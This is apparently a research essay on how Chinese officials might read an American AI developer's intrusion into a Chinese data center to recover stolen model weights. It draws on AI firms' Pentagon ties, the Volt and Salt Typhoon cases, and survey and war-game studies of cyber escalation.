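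The concern has a technical basis, because security software needs deep access to a computer and whoever controls its updates could abuse that access. But the list also included Recorded Future, CrowdStrike, SentinelOne and Claroty, which all told Bloomberg that they did not sell products in China, so banning their software does little to protect networks there. Mandiant was also on the list, nearly 13 years after it accused Unit 61398. The authorities seem to have been judging the companies as well as their products.

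Officials wrote the directive for Chinese companies and did not publish it, so it is better evidence of what they think than a press conference would be. But it also served China's long campaign to replace Western technology, and officials may have cited intelligence ties as a convenient reason to promote domestic software. Whatever their motives, such notices may have led thousands of people at Chinese companies to believe that an American security firm is probably connected to American spies. Some of those people would be the first to examine an intrusion by an AI developer.

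### AI companies' ties to the US government

Beijing has much better evidence of AI companies' ties to Washington, because the companies and the Pentagon announce their agreements. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a deal with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic and the Pentagon Need Real Alignment on AI* (2026). The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Department of Defense Begins Developing AI Weapons to Penetrate Chinese Networks* notes that OpenAI, Google and xAI also signed contracts for military, cyber and security work. Testifying to the Senate for Anthropic that December, Chhabra (2025) said that AI companies "have a responsibility to put America's national security first". He pointed out that Anthropic had stopped serving companies majority-owned from restricted regions such as China, wherever they were based.

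By March 2026 Claude was the only frontier model running on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to Citizen Digital's *China warns US AI military use can create 'Terminator' world*. Axios' *Anthropic ban may threaten the military's AI advantage over China* (2026) reported that the military had used AI in the operation that captured Maduro in Venezuela and was using it in Iran. Yao and Li (2026), researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, write that Anthropic asked the Pentagon whether press reports of Claude's role in the Maduro raid were accurate. If a developer has to ask how the military used its model, a foreign government has little reason to be reassured when the developer denies knowing about an operation.

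In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to use AI from Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and the startup Reflection on its classified networks, according to the Associated Press' *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI*. The Pentagon said the technology would help "augment warfighter decision-making". Amazon and Microsoft had done classified work for years, so the announcement may have changed little for them. One company's agreement called for human oversight when AI systems act on their own in a mission, and said constitutional rights and civil liberties must be respected. The constitutional clause might reassure Americans, but it would mean little to an official in Beijing worried about operations against China.

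Nvidia became a supplier of AI to the Pentagon's classified networks less than ten months after it publicly denied that its chips gave anyone remote access. This does not make the denial false, but Chinese officials now have another reason to distrust it.

The NSA acquired a formal role on June 2, 2026, when Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, agencies must develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing.

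Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* stresses that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," said Christopher Koopman, who heads a technology think tank. The executive order also creates a clearinghouse in which the government and AI companies coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes.

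The stated purpose is defense, and any access to models is supposed to come with limits on use. But a model that finds flaws is useful for both defense and attack, and the NSA does both. A flaw stays useful to an attacker until people install the fix. Chinese analysts would want to know what the agency does with models and flaws before then, and because the tests are classified, neither the developers nor Washington could show them much.

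Another part of the order weakens the idea that AI companies have official permission to hack. It directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers, under laws including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It makes no exception for a company whose AI agents are pursuing its own stolen model.

None of these ties alone would make a developer's break-in legally attributable to the United States, but a Russian or Chinese official with only hours to decide on a response would probably look first at the developer's contracts with Washington.

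### The reported search for weaknesses in China's power grid

In late February 2026 the Financial Times reported that the Pentagon was discussing a much more direct role for AI companies. According to the extract in OODA Loop's *Pentagon moves to build AI tools for China cyber operations*, the department was talking to leading developers about automated reconnaissance of power grids, utilities and sensitive networks in China and other rival countries, with AI tools looking for software flaws that the military could exploit in a conflict. The Asia Business Daily's account adds that the findings would feed into American war plans and that nobody had yet decided which companies would take part. The Financial Times relied on unnamed people familiar with the plans, and there is no public confirmation that any AI company agreed.

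China's Foreign Ministry responded on March 2 (Zhao, 2026, *Beijing expresses concerns over US plan to partner with AI firms*). In the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026), spokesperson Mao Ning said that the United States had attacked China's critical infrastructure even before AI and had engaged in pre-positioning there (gaining and keeping access to a system to be able to disrupt it later). She added that Washington was even asking big technology companies to "directly serve" its political and military aims.

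Mao was more careful than the FSB had been about Apple. She accused the US government of asking companies for help, which the Financial Times had reported, but did not accuse any company of giving it. The broader idea was already familiar in China. In October 2025, Shi Bowei, a lecturer at a provincial Communist Party school, had warned in China Daily that a "Silicon Valley-Pentagon axis" could lower the threshold for war and obscure who was responsible for what.

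Mao also said that China had made its concern clear to the United States "through multiple channels". If so, Beijing raised the matter privately as well as publicly, which would suggest that it was worried, but the only evidence for those conversations is the ministry's own statement. Mao promised to protect China's cybersecurity "with all measures necessary" but did not specify any.

The report would make a developer's search for stolen weights much harder to explain. To find one file in an unfamiliar network, the developer's agents would have to map the machines, look for flaws that let them in and move between systems. Someone surveying the network for a future attack would do the same. Investigators who identified the intruder as an American AI company might well conclude that the Pentagon's talks had succeeded.

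### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

During the same weeks, Anthropic showed that an AI developer could refuse the US military. It wanted contractual assurances that the military would not use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted on any use that the Pentagon considered lawful. On February 27 the administration ordered government agencies to stop using Claude, with a six-month phaseout, and on March 5 the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk (Yang, 2026, *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic*). The US government had previously reserved that label for companies from rival countries, such as Huawei. Anthropic sued. An analyst called Hegseth's first announcement "a power play aimed at destroying the company" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the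 Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*.

The dispute is strong evidence that Anthropic was acting independently, because a government does not normally try to destroy a company that acts on its behalf. Chinese officials did not treat it that way in public. On March 11, a reporter asked the Defense Ministry about the Pentagon's demands on technology companies. Its spokesman, Jiang Bin, warned that unrestricted military AI could bring about the world of the film *The Terminator*. His answer, reproduced in Tencent News' *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*, criticized the United States and did not credit Anthropic for resisting.

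Chinese commentators paid Anthropic more attention. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* (2026) surveyed articles in official, semi-official and social media and found that many took pleasure in Anthropic's troubles, because the company had campaigned for tighter restrictions on China. Many of the writers argued that the dispute showed the state was in charge, since companies could choose whether to work with the military but could not decide how it used their technology. Some cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop a commitment to pause training when its models reached certain danger thresholds as proof that state priorities always override company ethics.

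ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* quotes a blunter claim from TMTPost, a Chinese business and technology outlet, that advanced AI had never had a "neutral zone". Later events gave that view some support. OpenAI quickly made its own deal with the Pentagon, and after the May agreements Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the department had made sure to have several suppliers. According to Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), a presidential memorandum of June 6 lets the government end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against its policy.

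A few Chinese writers did take Anthropic's independence seriously. A column on the nationalist news site Guancha argued that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, feared powerful AI in anyone's hands and was not simply hostile to China. The column said Anthropic could accuse Chinese companies of copying its models and also refuse the Pentagon because it "draws red lines in both directions". Yang's China Daily article called the company's stance principled and quoted Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who said that punishing firms for keeping safeguards would teach the industry to put contracts first. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University warned that the line between the commercial and military sectors could become increasingly blurred.

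Some of this was propaganda. The Atlantic Council points out that Beijing benefits when American AI policy looks chaotic and American military AI looks dangerous. Science and Technology Daily (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, praised China's approach by contrasting it with a system in which a company must go to court to defend its refusal to build "autonomous killing machines". But it is hard to see the praise for Anthropic's principles as an attempt to portray American companies as tools of the state, since it suggests the opposite. The commentators' more common conclusion, that the state wins in the end, may well be sincere. Companies in China have to give the government data when it asks, and a writer used to that system could easily expect that American companies will eventually have to comply with their government too.

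The dispute would do little to convince China that a developer caught in a Chinese network was acting independently of Washington. Anthropic objected to two uses of its model and was willing to support many others. If someone stole its weights, the company and the US government would both want them back. A Chinese analyst who accepted that Anthropic had defied Hegseth over autonomous weapons could still reasonably expect it to work with the NSA to recover a stolen model.

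### The same reasoning in Washington and London

The US government has used similar reasoning about Russian and Chinese companies. In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned the sale of Kaspersky's security software in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) argued that Russian law could compel the company to help the FSB, and that Kaspersky's software had access to everything on a customer's computer. Russia could therefore use Kaspersky to steal data, install malware or withhold protection against a particular virus. The determination did not rest on proof that Kaspersky had misused its products, and the department added that it made no difference how good the software was at catching viruses.

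Kaspersky replied that its staff in Russia could see only data that did not identify individuals, and offered to change its American operations. The department answered that Kaspersky's leaders could change internal policies at will and that engineers in Russia would still have access. On the day of the announcement, it also put three Kaspersky companies on a trade blacklist, accusing them of cooperating with Russian military and intelligence authorities. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024) states this more serious charge without giving details.

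The case against Kaspersky was still stronger than China's case against Nvidia. Kaspersky did not dispute that it had to comply with FSB requests, whereas no American law required Nvidia to build in a tracking function. An American company can also fight its government in court, while a Russian company would have little hope of winning against the FSB. But in September 2026 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That argument closely resembles the one against Kaspersky, because both concern what a supplier could do.

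The Pentagon also keeps a list of companies that it says support China's military, and in June 2026 it added Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. Beijing accused Washington of overstretching the idea of national security (Zhang, 2026, *China slams US for labeling Chinese companies as supporting military*). Asia Times observed that both countries increasingly depend on private companies for military advantage. A month before it added the Chinese companies to its list, the Pentagon had signed up seven American companies for its classified networks.

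American prosecutors had much more specific evidence against i-Soon, a Shanghai hacking contractor, than Russia or China has produced about Apple or Nvidia. The U.S. Department of Justice's *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. And International Victims* alleges that i-Soon worked for at least 43 bureaus of China's security and police ministries and charged roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. The alleged targets included American newspapers and the foreign ministries of India and South Korea. The defendants were still at large when the department announced the charges, so no court had tested the allegations. But if they are true, Chinese agencies paid for particular break-ins, which is far better evidence of state involvement than a company's nationality or the access its products have.

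The FBI complained in *Beijing Leveraging Freelance Hackers and Information Security Companies to Compromise Computer Networks* (2025) that China "weaponize[s]" security companies and gains plausible deniability by doing so. Washington has since created its own program for hiring companies to break into foreign computers. The US program differs in important ways from the arrangement the prosecutors describe, because its targets are supposed to be criminals rather than newspapers and foreign ministries, and the White House announced it. But a Chinese official who caught a Participating Company could still quote the FBI's complaint back at the United States.

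Britain imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies, i-Soon and Integrity Tech, in December 2025. The UK government's *UK clamps down on China-based companies for reckless and irresponsible activity* (2025) said that i-Soon had targeted more than 80 government and industry systems worldwide, and that Integrity Tech had run a covert network used in cyberattacks. British cyber security officials judged it "almost certain" that China's network of private hacking and data companies supports state-linked operations. That judgment is about the industry as a whole and does not show that the state ordered any particular attack.

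Beijing protested in both capitals, and Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the NSA had used Britain as one of its "springboards" for attacking China's national time center. He asked Britain to explain its role. The ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the UK's Sanctions on Two China-based Companies* (2025) mentions Britain's membership in NATO and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance but offers no evidence that British officials knew of the operation. An American developer that rented a server in Britain to search for its stolen model could likewise leave the British government answering to Beijing for an intrusion it knew nothing about.

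## Volt Typhoon and the difficulty of telling spying from preparation for attack

Chinese investigators who found an American AI developer in one of their country's networks would want to know who had sent it and what it was doing there. US agencies similarly had to work out the purpose of Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese hackers who spent years inside American water, energy and transport companies but stole very little. The agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing for sabotage, but much of their reasoning could also apply to a company looking for its stolen model.

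### Why the purpose is hard to read

A hacker needs a vulnerability, access to it, and a payload, which is whatever the hacker does once inside. *Technical and Operational Considerations in Cyberattack and Cyberexploitation*, a chapter of a 2009 National Academies report, compares this to breaking into a filing cabinet. The vulnerability is a lock that is easy to pick, and the access is a way to reach the cabinet. Once the lock is open, the burglar can read, change or destroy the papers, and the lock looks the same in each case. The chapter concludes that the only technical difference between spying and attack is the payload. Before delivering it, a spy and a saboteur both have to acquire an administrator's rights, explore the network and hide their traces.

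Ben Buchanan, in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), applied the security dilemma to this problem. A state that wants to be able to disrupt a rival's networks in a war has to break into them in peacetime, even if it never intends to use the access. A state that only wants to defend itself also has reason to break in, because the best warning of an attack comes from the attacker's own computers. The state that discovers the intrusion can't tell which kind it has found. According to a summary at the Council on Foreign Relations, that state's leaders will probably be influenced by how much they trust the intruder, how important the network is and how threatening they find intrusions in general.

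Buchanan's example of a defensive intrusion comes from NSA documents that Edward Snowden leaked. To learn more about a group of Chinese hackers, the NSA broke into the intermediate machines the group used and then into five computers from which it launched its operations. There the NSA found the source code of new hacking tools and information about future targets, including biographies of White House officials. American defenders could use both to block the hackers. Google had a similar purpose when it entered the computer in Taiwan, and so would a developer that wanted to know who had its weights. But a Chinese technician who found the NSA on those five computers would have seen only that the NSA controlled them.

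Early access matters most for serious sabotage, because an attacker has to design it for a particular network. Buchanan and Cunningham (2020), in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, point to the hackers who cut off electricity in Ukraine in 2015 after long reconnaissance. Some evidence suggests that those hackers began as spies and changed their purpose later. Even an intruder that truthfully says it is only spying therefore cannot offer much reassurance, because it could use the same access for an attack the next day. Buchanan and Cunningham quote a 2013 textbook from the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, which observes that someone can turn surveillance into an attack by pressing a key.

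### What US agencies found

Microsoft and the Five Eyes governments exposed Volt Typhoon on May 24, 2023. Since mid-2021, the group had been breaking into organizations on the US mainland and on Guam, a Pacific island with large American bases. Microsoft judged with medium confidence that the group was developing the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis (Bamber and Shelley, *Major Cyber Incident*, 2026).

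By February 2024 American agencies had investigated break-ins at several organizations and were more certain. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), written with the NSA, the FBI and other agencies, stated with "high confidence" that the hackers were pre-positioning themselves to disrupt physical equipment.

The agencies based this judgment partly on the choice of targets. Most of the victims were in communications, energy, transport and water, and some were small organizations that served larger ones or important locations. A water utility has few secrets that a foreign intelligence service would want. The argument is weaker for the victims in communications, because phone companies have many such secrets.

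The hackers also did little once they had the passwords they needed. They came back to the same organizations over several years, apparently to check that their access still worked. In one network, they probably copied the password database from three of the main servers over four years. They kept access to some networks for at least five years. To avoid notice, they mostly used administrative tools already on the machines and deleted selected log entries. Spies hide too, so stealth alone is weak evidence that the hackers were preparing an attack, but spies would gain little by risking discovery for years while taking almost nothing.

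The most alarming evidence concerned control systems, the computers that run physical equipment. At one water utility, the hackers spent nine months moving through the network until they reached a server next to the control equipment. They looked through its list of saved connections, which potentially gave them access to treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. At another victim, they got into one control system and could have moved to a second. The documents they did take included diagrams of switchgear and other control equipment. The agencies warned that someone with such access could cause serious failures, for example by tampering with a server room's cooling.

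Together these findings make a strong case that the hackers were preparing for an attack, but that conclusion is inferred from their behavior. The advisory reported that they could have disrupted services, but did not report that they had done so or had orders to.

The group's more recent victims complicate the argument about targets. Kapko (2026) reports in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* that Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecommunications company Lumen, had notified hundreds of victims by October, including defense contractors, government bodies and universities as well as utilities. Defense contractors are obvious targets for espionage, so the group may be spying as well as preparing for sabotage. Ferren, Segal and Doshi similarly conclude in *The Cyber Gap* (September 2026) that China's goal in American infrastructure is "not simply espionage".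 They think China also wants leverage in peacetime, which it can have without damaging anything.

### The meeting in Geneva

Chinese officials may have confirmed part of this. In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that American and Chinese officials had met secretly in Geneva the previous December. Its sources were unnamed people familiar with the meeting. According to the Benton Institute's summary of the report, *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*, the Chinese delegation linked the intrusions at American ports, water utilities and airports to growing US support for Taiwan. This startled the Americans, who were used to hearing their counterparts blame criminals.

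Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* quotes an article in which the Chinese remarks are described as "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", though most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission. SecurityWeek adds that the Americans thought China wanted to scare the United States out of getting involved. If they were right, the remarks are better evidence of pre-positioning than anything in the victims' logs, because China would have to reveal its access for the threat to work but would gain nothing by revealing it if it were only spying.

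Beijing denied the story. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on U.S. Media's Distorted and False Report* (2025), Lin Jian, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, called it "complete disinformation" and accused the United States of attacking China's own critical infrastructure. In September 2025 another ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, repeated an older claim that Volt Typhoon was really a ransomware gang. He said American spy agencies and security companies had framed China to get more money from Congress (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the US Ganging up with Allies*, 2025).

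The denial is not very credible, given how much evidence the agencies published, but the Americans may still have misunderstood what they heard in Geneva. Lin discussed Volt Typhoon in one sentence and Taiwan in the next. An American listener could have mistaken a similar pair of complaints for a threat.

### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is another group of Chinese hackers, best known for breaking into American telecommunications companies. US officials generally treat its work as spying. ITPro's *FBI warns 'indiscriminate' Salt Typhoon hacking campaign has hit organizations* reports that the campaign affected more than 80 countries and quotes Brett Leatherman, head of the FBI's cyber division, calling it "a significant cyber-espionage campaign". An international advisory quoted by Decipher (2025) warned that data from phone companies, hotels and transport could help Chinese intelligence track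 people's communications and movements around the world. War on the Rocks compares the campaign to China's 2015 theft of millions of US federal employees' records.

Salt Typhoon's access may have been as dangerous as Volt Typhoon's. CISA (2025) described activity overlapping with Salt Typhoon's as an effort to keep "persistent, long-term access" to critical infrastructure networks. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security found that hackers, probably from Salt Typhoon, had copied the configuration files of three devices at a Canadian telecommunications company and altered at least one of the files. Someone with that much control over a network device could probably also shut it down.

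The clearest difference is in what the hackers took. Call records are useful to a spy right away, whereas a diagram of a utility's switchgear is useful mainly for interfering with the equipment.

### An intruder in a Chinese data center

China's Ministry of State Security made a similar judgment when it accused the NSA of hacking the country's national time center, alleging both spying and preparation for sabotage. It said the Americans had stolen data from employees' phones in 2022, entered the center's computers with stolen passwords in April 2023 and then used specialized tools to go deeper. City News Service reports that the ministry concluded the NSA was pre-positioning itself to "paralyze" the system. Security Affairs' *China finds “irrefutable evidence” of US NSA cyberattacks on time Authority* quotes the ministry's claim to have stopped the NSA from stealing secrets and sabotaging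 systems.

The time center is a research institute, but telecommunications, finance and power companies depend on its signals. The ministry warned that damage there could have disrupted all three industries, according to Fortune. A large AI data center might also combine research with services that hospitals or banks rely on. Investigators of a break-in there would then have to consider possible damage as well as theft.

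If they used the same indicators as the American agencies, they might interpret what they found as follows.

| What investigators find | What it suggests | How it could mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for very large files, or for one file's digital fingerprint | A search for stolen files | A saboteur might also want to find the model |
| Activity only on storage servers, ending within days | A search for stolen files | The intruder may have left a hidden way back in |
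| Attempts to reach power or cooling controls | Sabotage | The same administrators' accounts may open both storage and cooling systems |
| Dormant code on backup servers or on machines that assign work to the chips | Sabotage | The code might only report when someone runs the model |
| Repeated visits to renew stolen passwords | Sabotage, if the intruder takes little | The developer may be watching for new copies |
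| Administrator's rights, network mapping, deleted logs, rented relay servers | Either | Nearly every skilled intruder leaves these signs |

The best evidence that a developer had broken in only to search for its stolen weights would be that it looked for one file and ignored everything else. It could recognize an exact copy by its fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file's contents, but the fingerprint changes if the thief trains the model further or encrypts it. The developer would then have to examine many large files, including a Chinese laboratory's own models, and would look like a rival trying to steal them.

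A careful developer might look less like an ordinary spy than one that copied documents in bulk. If it wanted only to learn who had its weights, it would take almost no data out of the thief's network. If it also wanted to know whether the thief was making more copies, it would have to stay for months and keep its passwords current. Staying a long time and taking little is the pattern that led US agencies to suspect Volt Typhoon of preparing for sabotage.

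The location would count in the developer's favor. An AI laboratory holds many secrets, so investigators could easily explain an intrusion there as espionage, whereas the American agencies could not explain an intrusion at a water utility that way. Investigators would be less sure at a data center that also served the Chinese army or a power company. Even if they decided that the intruder was only collecting information, they might expect an attack to follow, since the August 2026 memorandum allows surveillance to prepare for one.

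### Whether states can rely on context

States have mostly tolerated one another's spying. Martin Libicki, a scholar of cyberwar, told The CyberWire that cyber espionage, unlike cyber attack, is "a legitimate state activity subject to a few caveats". Reconnaissance, which every country carries out, was also unlikely to start a crisis or a war, according to the Chinese textbook that described turning surveillance into attack.

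The public record supports this view. The United States responded to Volt Typhoon with warnings, diplomacy and an operation to disrupt a network of hijacked routers the group was using. China responded to the alleged intrusion at its time center with a public accusation. Each government believed that the other had prepared to sabotage vital services, but neither is known to have responded with force. In experiments, people also show a good deal of restraint when responding to cyber attacks.

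But these discoveries came in relatively calm periods. Writing in 2020, Buchanan and Cunningham point out that the United States and China had not had a military crisis since both developed offensive cyber capabilities in the mid-2000s, so nobody knew how they would behave in one. Network defenders search harder during a crisis, so they are more likely to find intrusions when leaders have the least time to interpret them. At the time, the two countries had no crisis hotline specifically for cyber incidents. Buchanan and Cunningham also found that Chinese military writers recognized how similar spying and attack look but did not discuss the danger of mistaking one for the other, though the available texts were old and few.

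International tension can make an intrusion look more dangerous than it is. In 1998, when the United States was close to a confrontation with Iraq, intruders entered the U.S. military's logistics and communications networks. John Campbell, the general in charge of information operations for the Joint Staff, worried that they could disrupt a deployment. Investigators eventually identified the intruders as three teenagers and their 20-year-old mentor, and nobody had retaliated in the meantime.

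A developer pursuing its stolen weights into a Chinese data center would give investigators little context for judging its intent. American agencies could compare Volt Typhoon's behavior across many victims, yet they still needed about nine months after the first disclosure to conclude with high confidence that it was preparing for attack. Chinese officials might have only the logs of one data center, with some entries deleted. They would also probably find the intruder quickly, because a company in a hurry makes mistakes. Buchanan and Cunningham note that an easily discovered intrusion can suggest that the intruder planned to use it immediately. A specialist might object that serious sabotage takes months to prepare, but officials might not consult one during a crisis.

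## War games, surveys and incident data on cyber escalation

Whether Chinese officials would retaliate against an AI developer they caught intruding into a data center depends partly on how people respond to cyber attacks in general. Researchers have studied this through records of past incidents, surveys and war games, and most have found that cyber operations seldom escalate. Marks (2019), in *The Cybersecurity 202*, a Washington Post newsletter, quoted the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider: "The emerging consensus among researchers is that cyberattacks aren't unusually escalatory." The headline suggested that hacking back by the US government might be less risky than people had thought. The research hardly covers intrusions by companies.

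### Incidents between rival states

Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness compiled a dataset of publicly known cyber incidents between rival states. According to the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, 61% of the incidents in the dataset's second version were espionage, 28% were simple disruptions and 10.7% were more serious attacks that degraded the target's systems.

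In a 2019 paper for the Cato Institute, Valeriano and Jensen used data from 2000 to 2016 to examine whether one attack led to another. They concluded that "attacks do not beget attacks, nor do they deter them." This is reassuring for a company considering hack-back, but it also undercuts one of the main arguments for it, that foreign hackers would steal less if they were hit in return.

The researchers could count only incidents that became public. If a government retaliated in secret, the dataset would show an attack and no response. Almost nine in ten of the incidents were also mild, involving only spying or simple disruption, so the data mainly show that states tolerate those. If a developer only read a server's logs, its action would resemble most of the incidents, but wiping a model from a data center would be closer to the more serious ones.

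A few serious cyberattacks have also not led to conventional conflict. *Navy – Private Sector Critical Infrastructure War Game* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2017) cites the Stuxnet virus, which physically damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, and an Iranian attack that wiped more than 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. But retaliation can badly harm a company without starting a war. If China wiped an American developer's servers in return for an intrusion, a researcher looking for military force would count that as another case of restraint.

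In *Invisible Digital Front*, Kostyuk and Zhukov (2019) compared cyber attacks with physical violence in Ukraine and in Syria's civil war, and found that the cyber attacks had little or no impact on the fighting. The Carnegie Endowment reached a similar conclusion about Russia's later full-scale invasion of Ukraine, finding that disruptive and destructive cyber attacks may have helped Russia modestly at the start but did negligible damage afterwards. These findings suggest that most cyber attacks are too weak to be worth a military response. They can't show whether a cyber attack could start a war, because the fighting had already begun.

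The same problem limits what anyone can learn from the cyber operations that accompanied the recent American attacks on Iran. Iran was also responding to physical force, so its reaction to the hacking is hard to isolate.

An earlier crisis with Iran, in June 2019, is more informative. After Iran attacked oil tankers and shot down an American drone, President Trump called off airstrikes at the last minute but allowed a cyber operation against Iranian computer systems. Iran's supreme leader then blocked any large, direct retaliation, according to War on the Rocks. The Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (Jensen and Valeriano, 2019) describes a similar choice by Russia. When Turkey shot down a Russian jet in November 2015, Russia responded with economic threats and cyberattacks meant to knock Turkish websites offline, but did not use military force.

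In both crises, a government used hacking instead of force, and the other side could see that it had avoided a worse attack. A developer that broke into a Chinese data center would not be replacing a planned airstrike, so Chinese officials would have no reason to see the intrusion as the milder option.

### What the public would support

Leaders may feel more pressure to retaliate if they expect the public to demand it. Sarah Kreps and Schneider tested whether Americans are less willing to retaliate for a cyber attack than for a physical attack with the same consequences. In slides published by the research firm NSI (2018), Schneider described nine versions of an attack on an American power plant. The versions differed in the weapon used (cyber, conventional or nuclear) and in the effect, such as economic damage or loss of life.

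Respondents were less willing to retaliate for a cyber attack than for a conventional or nuclear one. When a hypothetical cyber attack killed thousands of Americans, 42% supported retaliatory airstrikes, according to Good Authority, a political science site. Support was 55% after a conventional attack and 62% after a nuclear one. Still, 42% is a lot of support for bombing another country, though the hypothetical cyber attack was far worse than anything a developer would be likely to do.

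Kathryn Hedgecock and Lauren Sukin offer a different explanation in *Responding to uncertainty*, which also reports a survey experiment. They argue that covertness affects support for retaliation more than the weapon or the damage does. In their view, support depends on how certain a government is about who attacked and how long it takes to find out. On this account, people tolerate cyber attacks partly because attackers are hard to identify, and they might tolerate a covert bombing for the same reason.

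Another survey found that people's support for retaliation fell as the government became less certain about who had attacked. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) describes how Ryan Shandler and his colleagues gave 2,025 people pairs of scenarios and asked them whether to retaliate and against whom. In a typical pair, intelligence agencies might be 70% certain that China had attacked the United States, or 40% certain that Britain had.

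If uncertainty explains much of the restraint, a developer could benefit from that restraint only while nobody knew who had broken in. Identifying itself promptly might help convince Chinese investigators that it was looking for its own file, not preparing sabotage, but it would also remove the doubt that makes people less willing to retaliate.

Although Americans are reluctant to answer hacking with bombs, *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace* (Leal and Musgrave, 2023) found in another experiment that they support retaliation in kind. If Chinese officials think similarly, they would most likely respond to a developer's intrusion by hacking into the network of that developer or another American company.

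Between December 2018 and January 2019, Jensen and Valeriano used the polling firm YouGov to survey about 1,000 adults in each of three countries: the United States, Russia and Israel. Respondents read about a crisis between two fictional nuclear powers that were disputing territory. The researchers randomly varied whether a cyber incident had set off the crisis and whether respondents could choose cyber operations in reply. Only 9.9% of the Americans, 15.8% of the Russians and 5.5% of the Israelis wanted to escalate.

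In Jensen and Valeriano's data, having cyber options, or facing a crisis that began with a cyber incident, made little difference to how many people wanted to escalate. This supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that cyber operations tend to be stabilizing. They also report that Russians were more inclined to de-escalate when they had cyber options, but the shares were about 53% with the options and 49% without them, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

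The better evidence for their view comes from the Americans who wanted a proportional response. Among them, 110 chose a show of military force when they had no cyber options, compared with 66 when they did. Some people evidently saw cyber operations as a substitute for moving troops or ships.

An earlier survey of 800 people recruited online had similar results. According to The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018), about 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% preferred a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% wanted something more aggressive. In a related simulation, players representing Beijing preferred to wait, gather intelligence and lobby diplomatically. This is weak evidence about China, because the players may have been wrong about how Beijing would behave. None of these surveys appears to have polled people in China.

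### Officials and executives in war games

Survey respondents usually answer alone and quickly, while war game players, who may have relevant experience, debate a decision as a group, sometimes for hours. In American games held between 2011 and 2016, officials were surprisingly reluctant to use cyber weapons. Schneider's *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons* found that they did so only after conventional strikes had begun, and that they worried about provoking nuclear escalation.

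Players in a later series of games were much less reluctant. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran the same game with 115 teams and 580 players, about 71% of them American. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear power whose equally strong neighbor had stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and taken over the region. In a second scenario, the neighbor invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first.

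The researchers randomly assigned each team a cyber exploit, a vulnerability, both or neither. The exploit would probably cut off the neighbor's ability to launch nuclear weapons. Teams with the vulnerability were told that the neighbor had an equivalent exploit against them.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Planned a cyber attack on nuclear command, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
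|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and weakness | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Weakness only | 28% | Just over 30% of all teams without an exploit | None |
| Neither | 28% | Just over 30% of all teams without an exploit | None |

The game did not support many scholars' prediction that leaders who feared losing control of their own weapons would be tempted to strike first. Players who knew only of their own weakness often said it had made them more careful. All the teams that used nuclear weapons had an exploit. If the groups were about equal in size, 21% is only about six teams, so the difference could have been much smaller or larger in another run.

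The players' confidence in the exploit is the more convincing result. The researchers had described the exploit and the weakness in nearly the same uncertain terms, but players tended to trust the exploit and play down the weakness. Some teams without an exploit still wrote one into their plans. Many players considered a cyber attack on the neighbor's nuclear command less escalatory than other options, partly because it was covert.

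A developer's engineers could easily make the same mistake. If they found a way into the thief's server, they might assume that they could delete the file and leave unnoticed, and that anyone who did notice would consider the intrusion minor. The game is no evidence that a victim would consider it minor, because no opposing team responded to the players' moves.

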